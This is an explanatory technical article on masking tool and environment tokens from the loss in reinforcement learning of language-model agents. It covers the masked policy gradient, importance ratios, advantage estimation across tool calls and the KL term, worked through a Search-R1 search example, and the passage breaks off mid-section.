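# Masking tool outputs and environment tokens from the loss in agentic reinforcement learning

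## What does an agent's training trajectory contain, and who wrote each token?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use software, for example to query a search engine, run code or type commands into a terminal, then read the result and continue. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a training algorithm makes the choices that led to good results more likely. Each attempt produces one long text that contains both the model's output and the tools' output. Most training recipes leave the tools' output out of the calculation that updates the model. Names for this practice include loss masking, observation masking and retrieved-token masking. The model still reads the tool output, but it gets no training signal for how well it predicts that output.

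### How tool output enters the text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program samples a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. If $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the history, all the tokens before it, the model computes $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. Pre-training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, on the tokens of a large body of existing text.

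The model can assign a probability to any token, regardless of where the token came from. A trainer can therefore compute a loss on the text of an encyclopedia article as well as on the model's own reasoning, and has to choose which tokens to include in the loss.

Since a model can only emit tokens, it calls a tool by writing text in an agreed format. A surrounding program, the harness, does the rest. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, taught models to use a search engine this way. Their prompt asks the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags, any search query between another pair and the final answer between a third. The harness samples tokens until it meets a closing search tag, a closing answer tag or the end-of-sequence token, and then does one of three things:

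- If the model has written a query, the harness extracts it, sends it to the search engine, wraps the results in a pair of information tags and appends the whole block. Sampling resumes with the results now in the history.
- If the model has written an answer, the episode ends.
- If it has written neither, the harness appends a stock sentence, "My action is not correct. Let me rethink.", and sampling resumes.

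In the published runs, the harness allowed at most four such actions per question, and each search returned the top three passages from a copy of Wikipedia.

A trajectory is the full token sequence of one episode, including the prompt. Model-written tokens are those sampled from the model being trained, whether they belong to reasoning, a tool call or an answer. Observation tokens are those that enter from outside the model's sampling, such as retrieved passages, interpreter output, terminal output and the harness's messages. The harness can insert a stock first-person sentence amid the model's reasoning, so wording is not a reliable guide to authorship. Identifying who wrote each token therefore requires the harness's record of what it inserted.

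Other systems vary the format and keep the procedure. In Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, generation pauses at an end-of-query tag, and the harness inserts the documents between tags of their own. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VerlTool*, a training framework for many kinds of tool, give each tool its own set of stop strings, such as a closing Python tag for a code interpreter. With $x$ for the prompt, $a_i$ for the model's $i$-th turn and $o_i$ for the observation that follows it, an episode with two tool calls has the form

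$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, a_3).$$

### One search episode, counted

Jin and colleagues give an example in which the question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model they had trained by reinforcement learning without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model trained with search looked up the fragrance, found Britney Spears's name in the results, then looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran one more search on McComb before answering.

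The episode without that last search serves as a worked example, with invented, round token counts. After the prompt, it has 1,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 150 and the other 850 are observation tokens.

| Positions | Content | Source | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–35 | Reasoning: the singer's name is missing | Model | 35 |
| 36–45 | First query, about the fragrance | Model | 10 |
| 46–475 | Passages about the fragrance | Search engine, via harness | 430 |
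| 476–515 | Reasoning: the singer is Britney Spears | Model | 40 |
| 516–525 | Second query, about her birthplace | Model | 10 |
| 526–945 | Passages about Britney Spears | Search engine, via harness | 420 |
| 946–985 | Reasoning: the passages name McComb | Model | 40 |
| 986–1,000 | Answer | Model | 15 |

The split is lopsided because a ten-token query to the tool returns several hundred tokens. Real proportions vary with the task and with how much the model reasons between calls. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) reports that observations made up about 45% of the tokens in its 50,000 multi-turn terminal training trajectories, or roughly 320 million of 0.71 billion. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) reports a higher share, around 84% of an average turn, in preliminary experiments with the software-repair agent SWE-agent, where one command can print a whole source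 file or a long test log. The invented 85% is therefore high for terminal work in general but plausible, and in both settings the masking decision affects a large part of the text.

### Policy, reward and advantage

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the next token given the previous tokens. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which training changes. In the worked example, the policy produced 150 tokens and the search engine produced the other 850. The policy chose the queries, but the search engine's output for a given query does not depend on $\theta$.

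A reward is a number that scores an attempt. Jin and colleagues give 1 if the extracted answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate credit for good queries or reasoning. Rewards can also target behaviour along the way. Song and colleagues trained in two stages. In the first, they gave half a point for making at least one search and half a point for correct formatting. The final answer did not affect the reward until the second stage.

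Raw reward is a noisy training signal because success on an easy question is weak evidence about the particular choices that led to it. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a trajectory or token did than some baseline. The policy-gradient loss makes model-written tokens more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, with a push proportional to the size of the advantage. Common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline and how much they let one update change the model.

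Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, trains a second network, the value function or critic, to predict future reward from the history, and uses those predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token. It also limits the size of each update by clipping the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that sampled it. With a clip range of 0.2, if a token had probability 0.10 when sampled and has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further.

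Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, keeps the clipping and drops the critic. It samples several trajectories for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of five attempts at the fragrance question succeed, the average is 0.4, so each success is 0.6 above the baseline and each failure is 0.4 below it. The standard form then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. With a single reward at the end, every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to aimless filler or a well-chosen query. Both algorithms were designed for ordinary text generation and add up token losses over the entire output, which is harmless when the model wrote all of it. If they are applied unchanged to the worked example, the sum includes 850 tokens of encyclopedia text.

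### The reference model and the KL term

A policy that chases a narrow reward can drift far from the model it started as, and many recipes charge it for doing so. They keep a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the starting checkpoint, and measure how far the policy's predictions have moved away from it. Jin and colleagues describe the reference model as a "regularization anchor". The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a single position, with $v$ running over the vocabulary and $h$ for the history, it is

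$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid h)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose only two continuations are possible at some position, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4$, or about 0.19 nats. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows without limit as the policy favours tokens whose probability under the reference model is close to zero.

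The KL term is the penalty built from this quantity, and the KL coefficient, beta ($\beta$), is its weight against the reward:

$$\text{objective} = \text{expected reward} - \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Search-R1 uses a coefficient of 0.001, so a KL divergence that adds up to 20 nats over a trajectory gives a penalty of 0.02, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Trainers who use PPO have usually subtracted this penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss. In both cases, an implementer has to choose which tokens to measure the divergence on, and so must again consider who wrote each token.

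### What a loss mask does

A loss mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per token. The trainer multiplies each token's loss by its mask value before summing, so a token with a zero contributes no loss of its own. In the worked example the mask has 150 ones and 850 zeros, and the prompt also gets zeros. Jin and colleagues write the mask as an indicator $I(y_t)$, equal to 1 for a token the model generated and 0 for a retrieved one. They apply it to both the KL term and the policy-gradient loss, whose masked formula the next section derives. Their definition omits the harness's stock sentence, which is neither generated nor retrieved, but its tokens should get zeros because the model did not write them.

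"Mask" also has an older meaning in language modelling: an attention mask controls which earlier positions the model can read when it computes a prediction. If a trainer applied one to positions 526 to 945, the passages about Britney Spears would stay in the sequence, but the model would have to produce the answer without reading them. A loss mask doesn't change what the model can read, so the answer at positions 986 to 1,000 still depends on the retrieved passages, and the model can copy "McComb" from them.

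Deleting a token from the context goes further than either kind of mask, because it removes the token from the input and leaves later predictions with a shorter history. Agent developers delete tokens, or replace them with a short placeholder, to save money and stay within the model's context limit. They also call this masking. The "observation masking" in the subtitle of *The Complexity Trap* is a method for managing an agent's context and is unrelated to the training loss.

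Observation tokens still affect learning when they are masked from the loss. The model draws on the retrieved passages to produce its answer, so the gradient of the loss on the answer flows back through its internal representations of those passages. Training can therefore change how the model processes search results. The mask only stops the loss from directly pushing the model to make the words of those results more or less probable.

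### Where the practice came from

Leaving tool output out of the loss predates reinforcement learning for tool-using language models. In *AgentTuning* (October 2023), Zeng, Liu and colleagues collected 1,866 successful trajectories on six agent tasks, most of them from GPT-4, and fine-tuned Llama 2 models to imitate them. They formatted the data as chatbot conversations and computed the loss only on the model's turns. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the Llama 2 models were trained to copy every action token from a stronger model, and the loss had no advantage term.

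The convention was not universal even then. In *FireAct*, released the same month, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned question-answering agents with and without a mask on the observations, and tested them on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. With training data in a single format, masking barely changed the share of exactly correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.0% with the mask and 26.2% without it, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 34.6% and 34.4%. When the training data also included a second kind of trajectory, the smaller model did slightly better with the mask (24.0% against 22.2%) and the larger one did worse (24.8% against 30.2%). Chen and colleagues concluded that masking had no consistent effect in their setting. The unmasked scores of 26.2% and 34.4% are also the paper's headline results for Llama 2 at those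 two sizes, so its main runs probably trained on the observations too.

In March 2025, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher extended the mask to reinforcement learning for search agents, each with a brief justification. In R1-Searcher, Song and colleagues observed that the model is not supposed to generate the retrieved documents, and they wanted to keep those documents from interfering with its own reasoning. In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues warned of "unintended learning dynamics" if the optimiser treated retrieved tokens like the model's own. Later that year, Jiang and colleagues wrote that trainers already typically masked observation tokens, and gave the more technical reason that the policy in training did not sample them.

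## Why does the policy-gradient loss leave out the tokens a tool wrote?

Reinforcement learning aims to raise the average reward of an agent's trajectories. The exact gradient of that average has a term for every token the model wrote and none for tokens that came from a tool or the environment. Training without a mask on those tokens therefore adds terms that don't belong in the gradient.

### The gradient of the expected reward

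Let $m_t = 1$ if the model wrote token $t$ and $m_t = 0$ if it came from outside. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $x$ from the training set, and $P$ the probability distribution of the environment's output, which covers the tool's results and the harness's messages. The probability of a trajectory is then a product over its tokens:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(x)\prod_{t:\,m_t=1}\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\prod_{t:\,m_t=0}P(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

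If a search engine always returns the same passages for the same query, every $P$ in this product equals 1. A live web search or a program with random output gives smaller values.

The objective is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard route to its gradient, which goes back to the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992:

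1. The reward of a given trajectory doesn't depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$. A trainer can't estimate this sum by sampling, because it isn't an average over trajectories.
2. The identity $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$ turns it into one: $\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)]$.
3. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which the trainer can differentiate term by term:

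$$\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \underbrace{\nabla \log \rho(x)}_{=\,0} + \sum_{t:\,m_t=1}\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \underbrace{\sum_{t:\,m_t=0}\nabla \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}_{=\,0}.$$

The prompt and environment terms vanish because neither $\rho$ nor $P$ contains $\theta$. What remains is the masked policy gradient,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t:\,m_t=1}\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

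*Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) writes the trajectory probability as a product over only the model-written tokens from the start. This is exact when the tool is deterministic, and when the tool is random it omits only the probability of the tool's outputs, which has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

A better query brings back better passages, and the policy gradient accounts for this through the reward, which weights the query's log-probability. Suppose the model writes query A with probability $q$ and query B otherwise, and the final answer is right 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$, whose derivative with respect to $q$ is 0.6. The policy gradient gives the same figure by differentiating only the query's log-probability: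 A contributes $q \cdot 0.8 \cdot \frac{1}{q} = 0.8$ and B contributes $(1-q) \cdot 0.2 \cdot \frac{-1}{1-q} = -0.2$. The trainer therefore doesn't have to differentiate the search engine.

The derivation requires $P$ to be independent of the weights being trained. This condition fails if the tool is the same model, for instance when an agent calls a copy of itself to summarise a web page. The copy samples the summary's tokens from $\pi_\theta$ in a separate context, so the exact gradient includes terms for those tokens in that context.

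### The importance ratio between new and old policy

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of trajectories. After the first update, the policy differs from the older policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ that sampled the batch, and the exact correction is to weight each trajectory by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InterQ-RL*, state the result for agents:

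$$\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_{t:\,m_t=1}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Both policies use the same prompts and tools, so $\rho$ and every $P$ appear in both the numerator and denominator and cancel. Hao and colleagues needed the identity because they generated trajectories with a low-precision copy of the model, whose probabilities differ slightly from those of the copy being trained. Their method accumulates this mismatch over the model-written tokens up to each point and skips the observations.

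PPO and GRPO use a ratio for each token instead of the full product. At an observation position the correct ratio is $P/P = 1$. An unmasked trainer uses $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ there, which compares two predictions of a token that neither policy sampled. If an update raises the model's probability for some word in a passage from 0.02 to 0.03, the ratio is 1.5, well outside a clip range of 0.2, even though the search engine's behaviour hasn't changed. The error compounds in methods that multiply ratios over a sequence. With a ratio of 1.01 at each of the worked example's 850 observation tokens, the product is about 4,700.

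Jiang and colleagues describe observation tokens as "off-policy" and warn that they can destabilise training. The term usually refers to tokens sampled from an older or different policy, which an importance ratio can correct for. For observation tokens, that ratio would be $\pi_\theta/P$, and a search engine doesn't provide $P$. Even with the ratio, the estimate would be for a different task, in which the model writes the search results itself.

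### What an unmasked loss does to one observation token

The model produces its probabilities from logits, one real number $z_v$ for each vocabulary token $v$, with $\pi(v) = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the next token in the text is $o$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(o)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[o=v] - \pi(v),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[o=v]$ is 1 if $o$ is the token $v$ and 0 otherwise. When the model samples $o$ itself, the indicator averages $\pi(v)$ and the expected gradient is zero. Shen and colleagues use this fact to show that rewards received before an action can be dropped from its weight without changing the expected gradient. The same reasoning lets a trainer subtract a baseline from the reward.

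When a tool supplies $o$, the indicator has mean $P(v)$, so the expected gradient is $P(v) - \pi(v)$. This is zero for every $v$ only if the model's predictions already match the tool's output distribution. A cross-entropy loss also moves the logits in the direction $P - \pi$, so if every trajectory had a weight of 1, the unmasked loss would add ordinary supervised training on the tool's text.

Real updates carry an advantage $A$, which may be positive or negative. At a given history $h$ the expected push on logit $v$ is

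$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(\mathbf{1}[o=v]-\pi(v)) \mid h\big] = \mathbb{E}[A \mid h]\,\big(P(v)-\pi(v)\big) + \mathrm{Cov}\big(A, \mathbf{1}[o=v] \mid h\big).$$

If the advantage averages zero at this history, the first term is zero. The covariance remains, and it is positive for tool tokens that tend to precede success.

Suppose a live search engine responds to a query with a useful passage beginning with "Britney" half the time and an irrelevant one beginning with "Perfume" the other half. The model answers correctly 80% of the time after the useful passage and 20% of the time after the irrelevant one. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantage averages +0.3 after "Britney" and −0.3 after "Perfume". Without a mask, the expected policy gradient is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ on the logit for "Britney" and −0.15 on the logit for "Perfume".

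These pushes don't depend on what the model currently predicts. If it starts with the correct forecast of 0.5 for each word, one gradient step of size 1 on the logits moves its probability for "Britney" to 0.57, and ten steps move it to 0.95. The search engine still returns the useful passage half of the time, so the model's forecast is now worse. The higher probability does fit the successful episodes better, but that earns no reward, because the harness inserts the passage whatever the model predicted.

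Once the first word identifies the passage, the remaining words are fixed and the covariance is zero, but the average advantage at these later histories is +0.3 in the useful passage and −0.3 in the irrelevant one. For a word that the model gives a probability of 0.4, the push is $0.3 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.18$ upwards in the useful passage and 0.18 downwards in the irrelevant one. The same happens with a deterministic search engine, where successful and unsuccessful trajectories contain different passages because they contain different queries. GRPO's advantages average zero over a group of trajectories for one prompt, but not necessarily at each history within the group.

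The upward push shrinks as the word's probability approaches 1, whereas the downward push grows towards its full size of 0.3 as the probability approaches 0. Clipping limits the change within one batch, but the ratios reset for the next batch, so the probability can keep falling.

Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a model to query databases in *RETOOLSQL* and argued that an unmasked loss would reward the model for memorising the returned rows. The calculation supports this for successful trajectories, but in failed ones the same loss would push the model away from rows that the database returned correctly.

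*Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in the size of the gradient when training without a mask includes unexpected text from the environment. The formula suggests that unlikely tokens cause these spikes. A token with a probability of 0.95 under the model contributes 0.05 on its own logit, while a token with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.999, about twenty times as much. The model seldom samples such unlikely tokens, but an unfamiliar error log can contain many of them. A later section covers ablations that measure how much this harms a finished agent.

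### Search-R1's masked objectives and their denominator

Jin and colleagues build the mask into both training algorithms. With $r_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\mathcal{R})/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\mathcal{R})$ for the token's importance ratio, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the search engine and $y$ excludes the prompt $x$, their PPO objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} I(y_t)}\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\min\Big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_t\Big)\right].$$

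The indicator $I(y_t)$ is the loss mask, $\epsilon$ sets the clip range and $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$. For GRPO, they average over a group of $G$ trajectories and place the KL term in the objective:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_{t} I(y_{i,t})}\sum_{t:\,I(y_{i,t})=1}\min\Big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_{i,t}\Big) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\right].$$

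The mask appears twice in each formula, once to select the terms of the sum and once in the denominator, which counts only model-written tokens. In the worked example the denominator is 150, so each model-written token has a weight of 1/150. If a trainer zeroed the observation losses but still divided by all 1,000 tokens, that weight would fall to 1/1,000, less than a sixth as much.

Dividing the masked loss by the full trajectory length gives less weight to trajectories with a larger proportion of tool output. If that proportion were the same in every trajectory, the division would amount to a smaller step size for the policy-gradient loss. Suppose a group has two attempts, each with 150 model-written tokens. One searched, received 850 tokens of passages and succeeded, with an advantage of +1. The other ran a search that returned only 50 tokens and failed, with an advantage of −1. At the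 first update, when all ratios are 1, the masked denominator gives the two attempts total weights of +1 and −1. Dividing by the full length instead gives them $+150/1{,}000 = +0.15$ and $-150/200 = -0.75$, so the failure counts five times as much as the success only because its tool returned less text.

Jiang and colleagues divide by the summed lengths of the model's turns, which is the same count. Averaging within each trajectory gives a short trajectory the same total weight as a long one. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, offers this as an option, but by default it takes a single masked mean over all tokens in the batch, which gives longer trajectories more weight. If one trajectory has 150 model-written tokens and another has 450, the default gives the longer one three quarters of the total weight, while averaging within trajectories gives it half. The length of the tool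 output doesn't affect the weights in either scheme.

### Estimating advantages across a tool call

Because PPO gives each token its own advantage, it has to handle hundreds of consecutive positions at which the model made no choice.

The usual method is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction of future reward from the history just before token $t$, and $r_t$ here the reward received at that token. The method first computes a temporal-difference (TD) error, the change in the predicted outcome over one step, and then adds up later errors with decreasing weights:

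$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on what happened later in the trajectory rather than on the critic's next prediction. A trainer computes the recursion backwards from the end of the trajectory.

For an agent, the next step should be the next token the model writes. In the worked example, the second query ends at position 525, 420 tokens of passages follow, and the model's next token is at position 946. If the critic predicts 0.5 before token 525 and 0.8 before token 946, the TD error with $\gamma = 1$ is +0.3, so the query receives credit for the useful passages it brought back.

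A program can miscalculate advantages by treating each observation token as a step. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* gives 0.95 as a typical $\lambda$. With that value and $\gamma = 1$, the TD error at the final token, where the reward arrives, should contribute to the advantage at the end of the second query with a weight of $0.95^{55}$, or about 6%, because 55 model-written tokens follow the query. If the program also counts the tokens in the passages, there are 475 steps and the weight falls to about 3 in 100 billion. The advantage would also include TD errors from inside the passages, where a critic with a masked loss has had no direct training.

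Another mistake is to set the running quantities to zero at observation positions. The next value at the end of the query is then 0, so the TD error there is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, as though the episode had ended without reward. Every tool call would be treated as a failure, with a penalty proportional to the value estimate at that point.

NVIDIA calls the remedy carry-forward masking. It keeps the running quantities unchanged across positions outside the model's response, which avoids "phantom TD errors". verl, an open-source training library, does the same in two lines of code, one for the next value and one for the accumulated advantage, then normalises the advantages using the response mask. The loss still needs its own mask because the carried-over numbers remain in the advantage array at observation positions.

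*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that credit still decays at each model-written token even when environment tokens add no decay. When $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the value differences cancel in sequence, leaving the final reward minus $V_t$. A recursion that mistakenly steps through the environment tokens then gives the same advantages as one that skips them.

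Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that skipping observations still leaves a problem for the critic. A step within a response appends one token, while a step across a tool call appends a whole block of external text. They say this mixture pushes the critic towards averaged predictions, which makes the advantages less accurate. They instead treat an entire response as one action. The critic makes its prediction at the last token of the incoming query or tool output, and every token in the response receives the same advantage. In the worked example, the second query is then only one step from the answer.

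Li and colleagues report better results than token-level PPO on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle. But their method also moves clipping from single tokens to whole responses, so the comparison doesn't show whether the critic caused the improvement. Other designs use advantages at both the turn and token levels. *VAGEN* (2025) runs GAE first across turns and then across the tokens within each action, with separate values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ for each stage. *VETTA* (2026) centres the token advantages within each response and combines them with an advantage for the turn.

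### How the model still learns to read tool output

Kakkar and colleagues write that, with the mask in place, gradients flow "only through the model's own reasoning, tool invocations, and final SQL". They are right about which tokens have their own loss terms, but they overstate how much the mask restricts gradient flow inside the network.

*Selective Rollout* describes the usual computation, in which the trainer feeds the whole trajectory through the model in one forward pass and then reads off log-probabilities for only the model-written tokens. The output at each position predicts the next token. In the worked example, the output at position 945, the last token of the passages, predicts the model's first word of reasoning at position 946. The loss uses this output even though it was computed at an observation position, because the mask applies to the token being predicted.

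The loss on a later answer also reaches earlier passage tokens, as the first section noted. Suppose the model writes "McComb" in its answer at position $t$, and let $c_j$ stand for the model's internal vectors at an earlier position $j$, which position $t$ reads through attention. By the chain rule, the gradient of that word's log-probability includes

$$\sum_{j:\,m_j=0}\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\partial c_j}\,\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial \theta}.$$

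The vectors $c_j$ for the passage about Britney Spears depend on $\theta$, since the same weights process the model's own text and the tool's output. If the answer has a positive advantage, the update can change how the model represents the passage so that the birthplace is easier to find and copy. To prevent this, a trainer would have to treat the passage vectors as constants during the backward pass, which a loss mask doesn't do.

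The mask also only partly prevents memorisation. Kakkar and colleagues suggest that it guards against database contents leaking from training into testing, and it does remove the direct incentive to reproduce returned rows. But a model often copies from tool output into its own reasoning or answer. The loss includes those copies because the model wrote them, so training on a successful trajectory makes them more likely. In the worked example, the loss skips "McComb" in the retrieved passage but includes it when the model repeats it in the answer.

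## What does the KL term measure once tool output is masked?

If the policy and the reference model act in the same environment, observation tokens contribute nothing to the KL divergence between their trajectories, so masking those tokens still gives the exact divergence.

### Deriving the trajectory KL

The trajectory KL compares two distributions over whole trajectories. One is $p_\theta$, which the policy produces. The other is $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which the reference model would produce with the same prompts, tools and harness:

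$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}\right].$$

The prompt and environment factors cancel, as they did in the importance ratio:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t:\,m_t=1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

This equality holds for each single trajectory, before any averaging.

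The average can then be taken one position at a time. The history $y_{<t}$ already determines who writes token $t$, because the harness takes over only at a closing tag or another stop signal. At a history where the model writes next, the policy samples $y_t$, and the average of the log ratio over that sample is the next-token KL divergence. Averaging over histories gives the chain rule for agents:

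$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t:\,m_t=1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) states the same identity for whole actions instead of tokens. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the version for ordinary text generation, where the model writes every token.

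At an observation position, the next token comes from $P$ whichever model is acting, and the divergence of $P$ from itself is zero, so the zero in the loss mask is the correct value. This holds whether the tool is deterministic or random, and even if it is a neural network, as long as both models face the same environment. A later section covers cases where they don't. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li et al., 2025) trains a text-only model that asks a vision-language model about an image. Because the vision-language model is frozen, its answers count as environment output, and the GRPO update is applied only to the text model's own tokens.

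The KL term doesn't need to count the retrieved passages, even though the policy and the reference model would retrieve different ones. Suppose the policy writes query A 80% of the time and query B otherwise, the reference model writes each half the time, and each query always returns its own passage. The divergence at the query is 0.19 nats. The policy retrieves A's passage more often only because it writes query A more often, so the divergence over query and passage together is also 0.19 nats. A separate term for the passages would count the same change twice.

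### What the masked KL term regularises

Every term in the sum is conditioned on the full history, including tool output. The KL term therefore measures how differently the two models reason, call tools and answer given the same text. At position 946 of the worked example, both models have the passages about Britney Spears in context, and the term compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. If training has made the policy rely on search results more than the reference model does, the difference appears at positions like this one.

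The trainer feeds the reference model the trajectory that the policy sampled and computes the reference model's probabilities for the model-written tokens. The KL is therefore an expectation over the histories that the policy reaches, each weighted by how often it occurs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this weighting to prove that a small KL over sequences does not limit the largest next-token KL. In their proof, two models differ by 1 nat after a single context that occurs with probability $p$ and agree everywhere else, so the KL over sequences is only $p$ nats. They compare the copy of a model that samples text with the copy in training, but the arithmetic also holds for a reference model. If an error message appears in one trajectory in a thousand, the policy's response to it can diverge from the reference model's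 by 5 nats and add only 0.005 nats to the trajectory KL.

Estimates of the trajectory KL can be far off when the histories don't come from the model being measured. Fujikawa and colleagues measured this KL directly for eight language models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, by running every model and scoring every trajectory with all eight. They also estimated it from log-probabilities on one shared pool of trajectories. The estimates ranked the 28 pairs of models almost as the direct measurements did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but were too high by a median factor of 7.5. Some of that error comes from an approximation that holds only for nearly identical models, and some from the mismatch between the pooled histories and those the model would produce itself. A reinforcement-learning trainer mostly avoids this mismatch because the current policy, or a slightly older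 one, produced its batch.

Suppose the next-token divergence in the worked example averages 0.02 nats over the 150 model-written tokens. The total is 3 nats, so with Search-R1's coefficient of 0.001 the penalty is 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A change in behaviour that adds 3 nats of divergence therefore improves the objective if it raises the success rate by more than 0.3 percentage points. Dividing both the policy-gradient loss and the KL term by 150 doesn't change the balance between them.

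In practice, the divergence is unlikely to be a uniform 0.02 nats per token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on text that the trained versions wrote. On competition mathematics problems, which involved no tools, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric and bounded relative of the KL divergence) was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. If 2% of positions carried all the divergence in the worked example, three tokens would contribute 1 nat each. A token contributes about 1 nat if the policy always writes it where the reference model would write it 37% of the time. The penalty would still be 0.003, whether those three tokens were filler or the words that determine what the policy searches for.

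### Two descriptions of the KL term in Search-R1

Jin and colleagues write the KL term in their general objective as

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x;\mathcal{R}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x;\mathcal{R})\big],$$

where $y$ is the whole interleaved output, retrieved passages included. Yet they also mask the retrieved tokens in the KL loss.

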